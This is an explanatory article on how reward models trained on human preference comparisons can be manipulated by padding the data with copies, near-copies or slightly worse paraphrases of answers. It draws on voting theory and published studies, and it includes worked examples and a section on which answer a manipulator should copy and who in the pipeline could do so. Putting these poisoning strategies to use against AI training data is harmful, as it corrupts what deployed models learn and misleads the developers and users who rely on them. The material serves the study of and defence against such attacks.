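# Manipulating reward models by adding redundant answers to preference data

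## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what counts as a redundant answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers a chatbot might produce. Developers train it on preference data, which people called annotators create by choosing the answer they prefer from two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers then train the chatbot's language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some developers now use another AI model in place of the annotators.

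Because the scores shape what the chatbot later produces, someone may want to tamper with them. The obvious way is to record preferences that nobody holds. Another way is to keep every recorded preference genuine and change only the set of answers, by adding paraphrases or near-copies of an answer already in the data. Redundant answers can also appear by accident, since language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Whether they change which answers score highest depends on how training turns choices into scores.

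### From choices to scores

InstructGPT, a chatbot-like model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI's models wrote the answers. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers, which produced between six and 36 pairs. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. Two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, so the label depended on who did the labelling, or on chance, for roughly one pair in four.

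The reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next word, with one that outputs a single number. Researchers still build reward models this way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models go wrong, describes the same construction.

To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. If $r(x)$ is the score of answer $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ is

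$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $w(x,y)$ for the share of comparisons between $x$ and $y$ that $x$ won. The standard objective is then to choose the scores $r$ that minimize

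$$-\sum_{x \neq y} w(x,y)\,\log P(x \succ y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$$

The sum on the left grows when the model gives a low probability to something annotators often did. The sum on the right is a regularization term that penalizes large scores, with a strength $\lambda$ set by the developer. The theory needs this penalty. Without it, if every annotator prefers one answer to all the others, raising that answer's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that there is exactly one solution with the penalty.

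Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A second penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the ideal end point, where the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores. At $\beta = 10$, a score gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other by about seven, so a manipulator does not need to change the scores very much.

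*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the same preference pairs but scores answers using the language model's own probabilities. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing it and its probability when training began. Training adjusts the language model until these implied scores match the annotators' choices, so DPO needs neither a separate reward-modelling stage nor the reinforcement learning that follows it (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

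### Why the fitted scores follow an average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair of answers in a set equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate. An answer's average win rate is its chance of being preferred to another answer, averaged over all answers in the set.

The reason is a balance that holds at the best fit. Raising the score of $x$ raises the number of wins the model predicts for $x$. That improves the fit as long as $x$ really wins more often than predicted, and worsens it once the prediction overshoots. The fitting therefore settles where predicted wins and actual wins agree, apart from a small pull from the regularization term:

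$$\sum_y w(x,y) = \sum_y P(x \succ y) + \lambda\, r(x)$$

(An answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives this condition, up to the scaling of $\lambda$. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score of $x$ for every answer $x$ in the set, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher score. The order of the scores therefore depends only on each answer's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

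Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places lower. A candidate's average win rate is their total points divided by the product of the number of voters and the number of rivals.

An answer's average result depends on which other answers are in the set. If the set contains three versions of one answer, every other answer is compared with that answer three times, and those results count three times in its average. Padding the set with redundant answers can therefore shift the averages.

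*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit weights each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data. It also shows that, with enough data, the fit recovers the true preferences regardless of these weights if a single set of Bradley-Terry scores describes those preferences exactly. Padding the data with redundant answers therefore could not reorder the answers if all annotators had the same tastes and differed only by Bradley-Terry noise. A population with different tastes generally has no such set of scores, so the weights matter and padding can change the order. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT annotators is consistent with either noise or different tastes, and probably reflects some of both.

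The theorem also relies on assumptions that real reward models do not meet. The proof lets each answer's score vary independently, whereas a real reward model computes all scores from one shared set of parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which this sharing leads a reward model to score an answer below one that every annotator likes less, which could never happen with independent scores. The theory also assumes many comparisons per pair, but Procaccia and colleagues point out that a freshly generated answer may appear in only one comparison. The Borda result is best read as a description of the scores the training objective favors, and experiments are needed to determine how closely a given reward model matches them.

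### Copies, near-copies and paraphrases

An exact copy (or clone) of an answer is an added answer that every annotator values the same as the original. Identical text is the simplest case, but differently worded answers are also copies if no annotator cares about the difference.

Two answers are near-copies if every annotator values them almost equally. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of a response with one adjective swapped for a synonym. To make "almost" precise, they represent each answer as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts lie close together. They then assume that the difference between the values an annotator gives two answers is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their points, so answers that are close together must have similar values.

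A paraphrase expresses the same content in other words. Most paraphrases are near-copies, which annotators treat like the original, but some behave like weaker versions of it, and the difference matters a good deal. If annotators care about length or tone, for example, a long-winded paraphrase may lose to a crisp original nine times out of ten. It is then not a near-copy, even if its embedding is close to the original's.

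### Clones in elections

Voting theorists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with a story about the economist Nicolaus Tideman running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He also nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The paper then defines the property that the school's voting rule lacked. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A voting rule has independence of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes whether a member of the group wins or whether any given outsider wins.

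At Tideman's school each pupil named one favourite, so the extra candidate hurt the candidate she resembled. Under the Borda count, an extra candidate can help the candidate it resembles. Suppose 60 voters prefer candidate A to candidate B and 40 prefer B to A. A wins by 60 points to 40. Then B's party also nominates B2, a weaker version of B whom every voter places directly below B. The 60 voters rank A, B, B2, and the 40 rank B, B2, A. B now wins by 140 points to 120, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

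Politicians have nominated extra candidates strategically in elections that use a Borda count. In 1991 the parliament of Kiribati, a Pacific island state, used this method to choose which four of its members would stand for president. Each of the four factions nominated its preferred candidate and an extra one, according to the encyclopedia article *1991 Kiribati presidential election*. Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas* discusses this and other strategic behaviour under the Borda counts of Kiribati and Nauru.

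In the election of A and B, B gains because all 100 voters place B2 *below* B. If B2 were an exact copy, voters would rank the two level, and with half a point for each tie A would win by 120 points to 90, a bigger margin than before. Tideman's definition of clones covers both cases, and he calls candidates whom every voter would rank as tied "perfect clones". In preference data the difference is one of degree. Annotators who can barely tell a near-copy from the original will split almost evenly between them, so the result will be close to that for a tie. To gain as B did, a manipulator needs a version that annotators reliably recognize as a little worse.

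In both versions of the election, a majority prefers A to each other candidate, which makes A the head-to-head winner (voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner). Adding B2 doesn't change A's 60–40 lead over B, but it makes A lose the Borda count. Some elections have no head-to-head winner. If one annotator ranks three answers x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one, even though each annotator is consistent.

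Procaccia and colleagues apply independence of clones to reward models and make it stricter. Tideman's version requires only that the winner stay the same. Because the scores of all the answers are used to train the language model, the stricter version requires that a sufficiently close near-copy receive nearly the same score as its original, and that adding it change no existing answer's score by more than a small amount. They prove with a three-answer example that standard Bradley-Terry fitting fails even the version for exact copies.

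### Four ways to change the data

Four acts can look like "duplicates in the training data", but they work differently. Here, the target is the answer whose rank a manipulator wants to raise, and a rival is an answer that currently scores higher than the target.

The manipulator adds a copy of the target to the set and lets annotators compare it honestly with everything else. The target earns half a win from the tie with its copy, while the rival earns as much against the copy as it does against the target. An exact copy therefore narrows the gap only if the target beats that rival head-to-head. If the target loses, the gap widens, as it did for B. A visibly weaker version of the target works better because the target earns more than half a win against it.

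**Copying another answer.** The manipulator adds copies of a third answer instead of the target. The target gains on the rival if it beats the third answer more often than the rival does. It may then rank above the rival even if it loses their head-to-head comparisons. Because none of the added answers resemble the target, a search for copies of the target would find none.

**Repeating a labelled record.** This enters an existing judgement again as though another annotator had made it, without adding a new answer. Suppose ten annotators compared x with y, and six chose x. If one of those six records is entered five more times, x has won 11 of 15 comparisons, and its share rises from 60% to 73%. The tally is now false, even though each record matches a genuine judgement, and this can happen even in a population with identical tastes. If all ten records are repeated together, the share stays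 at 60% and only the pair's weight in the fit increases, the milder effect that Pukdee and colleagues describe. Repetition can also cause overfitting, a side effect engineers know well. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in one pass when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, where a single answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. They had to process all the pairs from each prompt together to avoid this.

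**Adding false labels.** The manipulator records a preference that the annotator does not hold. This is the usual form of poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns, and it does not require copies of an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have a motive to do this, because a voter under a Borda count can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

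Padding includes copying the target answer and copying another answer. In both cases, the labels are honest and the record of every existing pair is unchanged.

Who could do each depends on who controls the answers and who controls the labels.

| | Copy the target | Copy another answer | Repeat a record | Add false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator | Only where annotators influence the answers | Only where annotators influence the answers | Only if the same pair comes round again | Yes |
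| User giving feedback | Indirectly, through the prompts | Indirectly, through the prompts | By sending and rating the same prompt again | Yes |
| Pipeline, by accident | Yes, though with no target in mind | Yes | Yes, for instance when two datasets overlap | Only through errors, such as swapped columns |

The data supplier, meaning a company that sells preference data or anyone who publishes a dataset, has the most freedom to manipulate it. The supplier chooses the answers as well as passing on the labels, and it can add redundant answers even if its annotators are honest.

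An annotator usually sees two answers that someone else generated and can only choose between them. But Procaccia and colleagues mention that crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic could talk with the model about any topic they liked, and someone who can choose the topic has some influence over which answers come up.

When a developer trains on customers' reactions, users can influence the preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks users of its college-admissions chatbot how helpful the responses are. A user cannot insert an answer, but can send many versions of one prompt and get many versions of one answer back. Ouyang and colleagues limited this kind of influence by removing prompts that shared a long opening and accepting at most 200 prompts per user. Both measures apply only to prompts, so the answers to a single prompt can still include many near-copies.

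That last situation can arise without a manipulator. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a given prompt tend to cluster around a few responses, so the same substantive answer appears repeatedly with its explanation reordered or a little more padding. The number of versions in the set depends as much on sampling and filtering as on annotators' preferences. A developer can often find exact copies and merge them before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with because someone first has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

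## One duplicated answer that changes the winner

In their proof, Procaccia and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand. It has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three types of annotator. At first $a$ has the highest score and $c$ the lowest. Adding one exact copy of $c$ gives $b$ the highest score.

| Annotator type | Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
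|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| 2 | 30% | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| 3 | 30% | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ |

Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with scores of ln 100, ln 10 and ln 1 for its first, second and third choices. An annotator therefore picks their first choice over their second, or their second over their third, 91% of the time, and their first over their third 99% of the time. Individual annotators are quite consistent, so most of the disagreement in the data comes from the mix of types.

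Types 1 and 2, who make up 70% of annotators, prefer $a$ to $b$. After allowing for noise, a randomly drawn annotator picks $a$ over $b$ with probability 0.64. Types 1 and 3 also make up 70% and prefer $b$ to $c$, so an annotator picks $b$ over $c$ with the same probability. Types 2 and 3 prefer $c$ to $a$ but make up only 60%, so an annotator picks $c$ over $a$ with probability 0.55. The majorities form a cycle, so no answer beats both of the others head-to-head.

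The order of the fitted scores follows each answer's total wins, where an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win:

| Answer | Against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Total | Total with one copy of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| $c$ | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Every answer does as well against the copy as against $c$, so the last column adds the "against $c$" figures a second time. Answer $a$ loses to $c$, while $b$ beats it comfortably. With $c$ in the set twice, that difference counts twice and outweighs the lead $a$ had.

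Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these totals, with a negligible penalty on large scores, gives scores of about 0.12 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and −0.12 for $c$. With the copy, the scores are about 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09. The differences are small, but at $\beta = 10$ the original scores multiply the odds of $a$ against $b$ by 3.3. The new scores divide those odds by 2.7, so adding one redundant answer changes them ninefold.

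The proof uses an exact copy of $c$, but a near-copy would also change the winner. With the copy added, $b$ leads $a$ by 0.10, so $b$ still wins if annotators treat $c$ and its copy slightly differently.

### How far each copy moves the totals

A general rule follows from the way the totals add up. It is simple arithmetic rather than a theorem from the paper. Write $S(x)$ for the total wins of answer $x$, and suppose that labels are honest and annotators compare every pair equally often. Each copy of an answer $z$ adds $P(x \succ z)$ to the total of $x$ and $P(y \succ z)$ to the total of $y$. Adding $k$ copies therefore changes the gap between $x$ and $y$ by

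$$\Delta\big[S(x)-S(y)\big] = k\,\big[P(x \succ z) - P(y \succ z)\big], \qquad P(z \succ z) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the example, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.09. Adding a copy of $c$ changes that gap by 0.45 − 0.64 = −0.19, about twice what $b$ needs to overtake $a$. The lead switches to $b$ once $c$ makes up about 43% of the set, up from 33%.

Suppose someone wants to protect the lead of $a$ and adds paraphrases of $a$ that annotators treat like the original. Each paraphrase gives $a$ half a win but gives $c$ 0.55 of a win, because $c$ beats $a$. The lead of $a$ over $c$ starts at 0.18 and shrinks by about 0.05 with each paraphrase. With four paraphrases, $c$ moves into first place with 3.61 wins, ahead of $a$ with 3.59 and $b$ with 2.94.

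Copying one of the other answers doesn't raise its rank either. A copy of $b$ gives $b$ 0.50 and $a$ 0.64, so $b$ falls further behind. A copy of $c$ gives $c$ 0.50 and $b$ 0.64, so $c$ can never catch up with $b$ this way.

| Copied answer | Who is first afterwards |
|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ up to three copies, then $c$ |
| $b$ | $a$, by a growing margin |
| $c$ | $b$, from the first copy |

A manipulator who wants $b$ to win should therefore copy $c$, and one who wants $c$ to win should copy $a$, the current leader. In both cases, the manipulator copies an answer that the target beats and that the target's main rival does less well against.

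With very many copies of $z$, the original totals hardly matter, and the ranking approaches the order of the answers' win rates against $z$. Since $z$ scores one half against itself, it ends up first if it beats every other answer head-to-head, and below any answer that beats it. Heavy padding can therefore promote a target that wins every head-to-head comparison but trails on average win rate, while for any other target it eventually backfires.

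A few copies of an answer can make it win even when many copies would not. Suppose target $t$ beats $x$ 60% of the time, $x$ beats $y$ 70% of the time, and $y$ beats $t$ 55% of the time. The totals are 1.60 for $x$, 1.55 for $t$ and 1.35 for $y$. Adding one copy of $t$ puts $t$ first with 2.05, against 2.00 for $x$ and 1.90 for $y$. But $y$ gains 0.05 on $t$ with each copy, so it ties $t$ at the fourth copy and leads from the fifth. *Cloning in Elections* (2014), a study of how candidates can benefit from copies, proves a similar condition for the Borda count with an even number of voters. A manipulator who copies only their favourite candidate can be sure of winning exactly when some number of copies is enough to overtake every rival ahead but not so many that a rival behind catches up.

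That guarantee has to hold however the voters rank the copies against each other. The worst case for the manipulator is an even split, where every copy gets the same number of points. Random ordering produces this split on average, so a manipulator who adds paraphrases that annotators can't tell apart should plan for it.

The same study gives an example, with no cycle at the top, in which copying the target fails but copying another candidate succeeds. Three voters rank four candidates $a, c, b, d$, and a fourth ranks them $d, c, b, a$. Candidate $a$ wins the Borda count with 9 points to 8 for $c$, and three of the four voters rank it first. Adding copies of $c$, the target, widens $a$'s lead, because $a$ gains three points per copy while $c$ gains about two. Replacing $b$, which has only 4 points, with three versions of itself gives $c$ 16 points and $a$ 15. Each extra version of $b$ adds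 four points to $c$ and three to $a$, because all four voters place $c$ above $b$ but only three place $a$ above it.

### Paraphrases that are slightly worse

A visibly weaker version of the target works better than an exact copy, as B2 did for B. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a study of voting rules, analyzes the extreme case, where every voter ranks the added candidates just below $b$. Adding enough such candidates will overturn any Borda lead that $a$ has over $b$, provided at least one voter prefers $b$ to $a$.

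Preference data usually falls between a tie and a certain win. Suppose we extend the three-answer example with a paraphrase of $b$ that every annotator values less than $b$ by the same amount. By the gap rule, the paraphrase helps $b$ against $a$ only if it loses to $b$ more than about 67% of the time. Below that, $a$ gains more than $b$ does. One long-winded paraphrase that loses to $b$ 90% of the time is enough to put $b$ first, with 2.40 against 2.31 for $a$.

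A filter that removes only near-identical texts may leave such paraphrases in. To produce them, the manipulator must make the text worse in a way that all kinds of annotators dislike. Just making it longer would fail with annotators who like long answers.

To choose which answer to copy, the manipulator also needs to know roughly how often the target and its rivals beat each option. A data supplier can estimate this from its own labels, while an outsider has to guess. *Cloning in Elections* proves that finding the cheapest successful combination of copies under the Borda count is NP-hard when some candidates cost more to copy than others, so no efficient method is known for all cases. This offers little protection when a prompt has only a handful of distinct answers, because the manipulator can try every option.

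### Why annotators have to disagree

Copies of $c$ could reverse the ranking of $a$ and $b$ because $a$ does better than $b$ against some answers and worse against others. If $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against every answer in the set, including $x$ and $y$ themselves, the bracket in the gap rule is never negative, so copying answers already in the set cannot lift $y$ above $x$.

If every annotator values $x$ more than $y$, adding answers of any kind cannot help $y$ overtake $x$. Every annotator is more likely to choose $x$ over any third answer than to choose $y$ over it, and averaging over annotators preserves this inequality. *Cloning in Elections* proves the corresponding result for ranked ballots, where copying can make a candidate win only if no rival ranks above that candidate on every ballot.

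In a population that shares one set of Bradley-Terry scores, everyone agrees about every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $P(x \succ z)$ increases with $r(x)$, so if $r(x) > r(y)$, then $P(x \succ z) > P(y \succ z)$ for every $z$. Each added copy therefore increases the lead of $x$, and no number of copies can change the order. This holds even when choices are very noisy, provided the noise has the same source for everyone and there are enough comparisons to average it out.

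With limited data, adding copies can help a manipulator even when everyone has the same tastes, because each copy gives another chance of a high score by luck. In simulations of chatbot leaderboards in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), adding a copy of a model raised its best rank by around eight places on some leaderboards.

A developer may not be able to tell whether a split in the labels comes from noise or from disagreement between annotators. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations in which annotators choose $a$ over $b$ exactly one time in three. In the first, everyone slightly prefers $b$. In the second, half the annotators almost always choose $b$ and the other half choose $a$ about two times in three. The records for that pair look the same in both populations, but padding the data with redundant answers could affect only the second.

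Records for three or more answers are more informative because odds multiply in a Bradley-Terry population. In the three-answer example, the odds of $a$ against $b$ and of $b$ against $c$ are both 1.77 to 1. If everyone shared the same scores, the odds of $a$ against $c$ would be about 3.1 to 1, and $a$ would win 76% of the time. It wins 45%, a sign that one set of scores does not describe these annotators. A developer needs many labels for each of the three pairs to run this check, but ordinary preference data rarely contain that many.

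Padding can work even when disagreement doesn't produce a cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer beats the first just over 50% of the time and the third 52% of the time, so it is the head-to-head winner. But the first answer beats the third 57% of the time. If the third answer's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, with the rest split equally between the other two, the first answer overtakes the second. Such a small change is enough because the second answer's original lead was tiny.

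The same group looked for this sensitivity in opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. They took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, grouped respondents by political leaning, and used a statistical model of choice to estimate how much each group valued each option. They then ranked the options by average win rate under different mixes of options. In 306 questions, about 20%, at least one change from an equal mix altered the order, and in 136 questions, about 9%, it altered the top choice. For example, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With an equal mix, the third of the four options ranked first, although it was only the second or third preference of every group, and a modest change in the mix produced a different winner.

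In half of the sensitive questions, shifting less than 23% of the mix from some options to others was enough to change the order. Adding two extra copies of one option to a set of four shifts 25%, though not necessarily in the direction that changes the order. These figures are only a rough guide to how common the problem might be, because survey options are not chatbot answers and three political groups capture only some of the ways people differ. But in four questions out of five, no change of mix could reorder the options, so padding often can't change the order even when people disagree in ordinary ways.

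### What changes when comparisons are unequal

The gap rule assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, but real pipelines generate some answers more often than others. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for this case too. If a pipeline draws both answers in each comparison independently, the fitted scores follow the average win rate against a randomly drawn answer, so common answers count for more. Drawing $c$ more often then has the same effect as adding copies of $c$. A supplier who controls the sampling can therefore change the winner without adding new text.

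When the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, different answers face different opponents and the Borda result no longer holds. In the three-answer example, suppose the data include only two of the three possible pairs, all labeled honestly. The model can then fit both pairs exactly. Leaving out $a$ against $c$ makes $a$ first, leaving out $a$ against $b$ makes $b$ first, and leaving out $b$ against $c$ makes $c$ first. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the problem more generally by measuring how far average user satisfaction falls short of the best achievable. For RLHF, they find that dependent sampling removes the worst-case limit on this shortfall, which otherwise depends on how consistent individual choices are.

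Some developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. A 55% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, and the fit ranks answers by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the three-answer example, every answer beats one other, so all three tie. Adding one copy of $c$ still decides the winner, because $b$ then has 2.5 wins, $c$ has 2 and $a$ has 1.5.

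But majority labels do protect a head-to-head winner, because an answer that beats every other answer will also beat a copy of any of them. In the election where B's party nominated the weaker candidate B2, majority labels would have kept A in first place. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result for data in which a single evaluator labels each pair. The protection fails only when there is no head-to-head winner, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the majority preferences must then contain a cycle. A cycle among answers ranked below a head-to-head winner does not affect the winner.

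A more basic difficulty is that a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Its win rate is then either zero or one, and a model with a separate score for every answer would learn almost nothing. A real reward model can learn from such data because it gives similar texts similar scores, in effect pooling their results. Twenty paraphrases with one comparison each may act much like one answer with twenty comparisons, and the theory would apply to groups of similar answers instead of individual texts. Procaccia and colleagues suggest forming these groups explicitly by clustering answers before fitting the model.

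### Whether direct preference optimization has the same weakness

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and answers drawn independently, the scores implied by DPO also rank answers by average win rate. Gölz and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent in their analysis. The calculation for $a$, $b$ and $c$ therefore applies unchanged to DPO.

Because these scores are relative to the model's starting probabilities, adding a copy of $c$ to the data would make DPO raise the probability of $b$ by a larger factor than that of $a$. The model might still write $a$ more often than $b$ if it was much more likely to write $a$ before training.

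Shirali and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO in a small artificial setting with 40 possible answers and three types of annotator. The policy mostly followed the Borda order, favouring a compromise over the answers with the highest average value. The test did not include added copies, so it supports the link between DPO and average win rate but does not measure how strongly padding affects a language model trained with DPO.

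### The "Describe Paris" experiment

To test whether the effect appears in a trained network, Procaccia and colleagues built two datasets of answers to the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, wrote the answers and simulated the annotators.

For each comparison in the original dataset, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, allowing the same topic twice. The model wrote a short description of Paris focused on each. They then drew one of three annotator types and told the model to choose as that person would:

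| Annotator type | Share | Really likes | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 2 | 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 3 | 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

This is the population from the proof, with romance as $a$, art as $b$ and food as $c$. The padded dataset used the same annotators but added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, each with newly written answers.

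The reward model was a small neural network that took an answer's embedding as input and produced one score. The researchers got the embeddings from an OpenAI model and reduced them to 1,500 numbers each using principal component analysis, a standard compression method. The network had two layers, with 32 units in each hidden layer. The researchers trained it for 500 steps in each of 20 runs and compared the average scores of romance, art and food answers.

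The network scored romance highest when trained on the original data and art highest when trained on the padded data. The proof predicts this switch from $a$ to $b$ when someone copies $c$. The switch occurred even though no answer appeared in more than one comparison, which suggests that the network was pooling similar texts. With the paper's alternative fitting method, which gives similar answers less weight, the average scores stayed roughly the same.

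Restaurant answers made up a quarter of the padded set, and about 44% of the comparisons included at least one. If data were unlimited and the annotators always followed their stated tastes, art would overtake romance once restaurants made up a little over 10% of the answers. The experiment did not test shares below a quarter, so it does not show how little padding would change the order in practice.

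Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are large enough to rule out chance as the only explanation for the change. A rough calculation gives weaker support for that claim. If annotators always follow their stated tastes, romance should lead art by 0.033 in average win rate in the original data and trail it by 0.050 in the padded data. In samples of 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors of those gaps are about 0.025 and 0.030, so the predicted swing between the datasets is only about twice its standard error. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the randomness of training, but apparently every run used the same labels. The result agrees with the theory, but the proof is the main reason to believe it. Repeating the experiment with several freshly drawn datasets would be easy and would show whether chance alone could explain the change.

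The design also favours the effect. The researchers chose the annotator types to form a cycle, with the majorities close enough for a single copy to change the order. They used one prompt and told the model which topic to write about. They note that a plain request to describe Paris would probably produce more balanced answers, less sharply divided by topic. They draw no conclusion about how common harmful copies are in real data.

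The added restaurant descriptions were new text on a closely related topic, not paraphrases. They count as near-copies only because the simulated annotators were expected to treat them like food. The experiment therefore resembles a dataset with too many answers of one kind more than an attacker rewording one answer many times. A network might pool true paraphrases even more strongly, since their embeddings would be closer together, but this experiment didn't test that.

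Procaccia and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. No one appears to have replicated the Paris experiment by late 2026. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, which all three original authors co-wrote, presents the theorem but cites no replication. There is still no evidence from human annotators choosing between ordinary chatbot answers, with and without added paraphrases.

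## Duplicates when annotators choose among more than two answers

So far, annotators have chosen between two answers at a time. If they see three or more and record only their favourite, adding an equally good copy of the target hurts the target because the two split the votes. In the election at Tideman's school, an extra candidate hurt the girl she resembled in the same way.

### The assumption that other options do not matter

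When annotators pick a favourite from a set $C$ of answers, developers usually extend the Bradley-Terry model like this:

$$P(x \text{ chosen from } C) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in C} e^{r(y)}}$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With more than two, the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are still $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$, regardless of which other answers are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

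The classic objection to IIA is an example about buses, which *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits to the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose half of all commuters prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones, and a second company starts running red buses. Commuters who prefer blue still take the blue bus, so the two red companies should share the other half. But IIA requires the odds between the blue bus and the original red bus to stay even. If the two red buses are equally popular, each of the three buses gets a third of the commuters, so two-thirds ride red buses.

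Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply this objection to chatbots. In one example, the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline". People who would choose "dog" over "cat" have no reason to switch when a synonym for "cat" is added, but the formula implies that some of them will.

### How two good answers lose to one

Xu and colleagues analyze a case with two types of message and two kinds of people. Each person prefers every message of one type to every message of the other, and doesn't care which message of the preferred type they get.

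Suppose 60% of annotators prefer style A and 40% prefer style B. If they choose between one answer in each style, the A answer gets 60% of the choices. Adding a second A answer causes what voting theorists call vote splitting. If A's supporters divide evenly between the two A answers, each gets 30% of the choices and the B answer gets the most, with 40%.

The fitted scores follow these shares. With one A and one B, A scores higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With two As, B scores higher than each A by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. At $\beta = 10$, the first set of scores multiplies the odds of A against B by 58, while the second divides them by 18. The second set therefore trains the language model towards the style that most people like less, even though every annotator answered honestly. This is the perverse incentive in the paper's title. Xu and colleagues prove that it arises both with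 a separate reward model and with DPO.

A manipulator who wants B to win would therefore add paraphrases of A, so a search for copies of B would find nothing. One extra A is enough if fewer than two-thirds of annotators prefer style A. If 90% prefer it, A would still win with seven extra copies, tie with eight, and lose with nine, because its supporters would then be split ten ways.

This calculation assumes that the copies appear in the same question. If a pipeline instead draws three answers at random from a pool, some questions contain two As and one B, but others contain one A and two Bs, which splits the B vote. If the reward model gives all As the same score and all Bs the same score, B scores higher only when As make up more than 80% of the pool. Starting from equal numbers, a manipulator would need to add more than three As for each original one. The threshold falls to about 68% with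 four answers per question and approaches 60% with very long lists. A manipulator who can decide which answers appear together needs far fewer copies than one who can only add to the pool.

The quality of the copy also matters, but in the opposite way from pairwise data. In pairwise data, a visibly weaker version of the target helps the target, which reliably beats it. When annotators record only their favourite answer, nobody picks the weaker version, so it takes no votes from the original and the scores of A and B don't change. A real reward model might still lower A's score, because it gives similar texts similar scores and the weaker version never wins.

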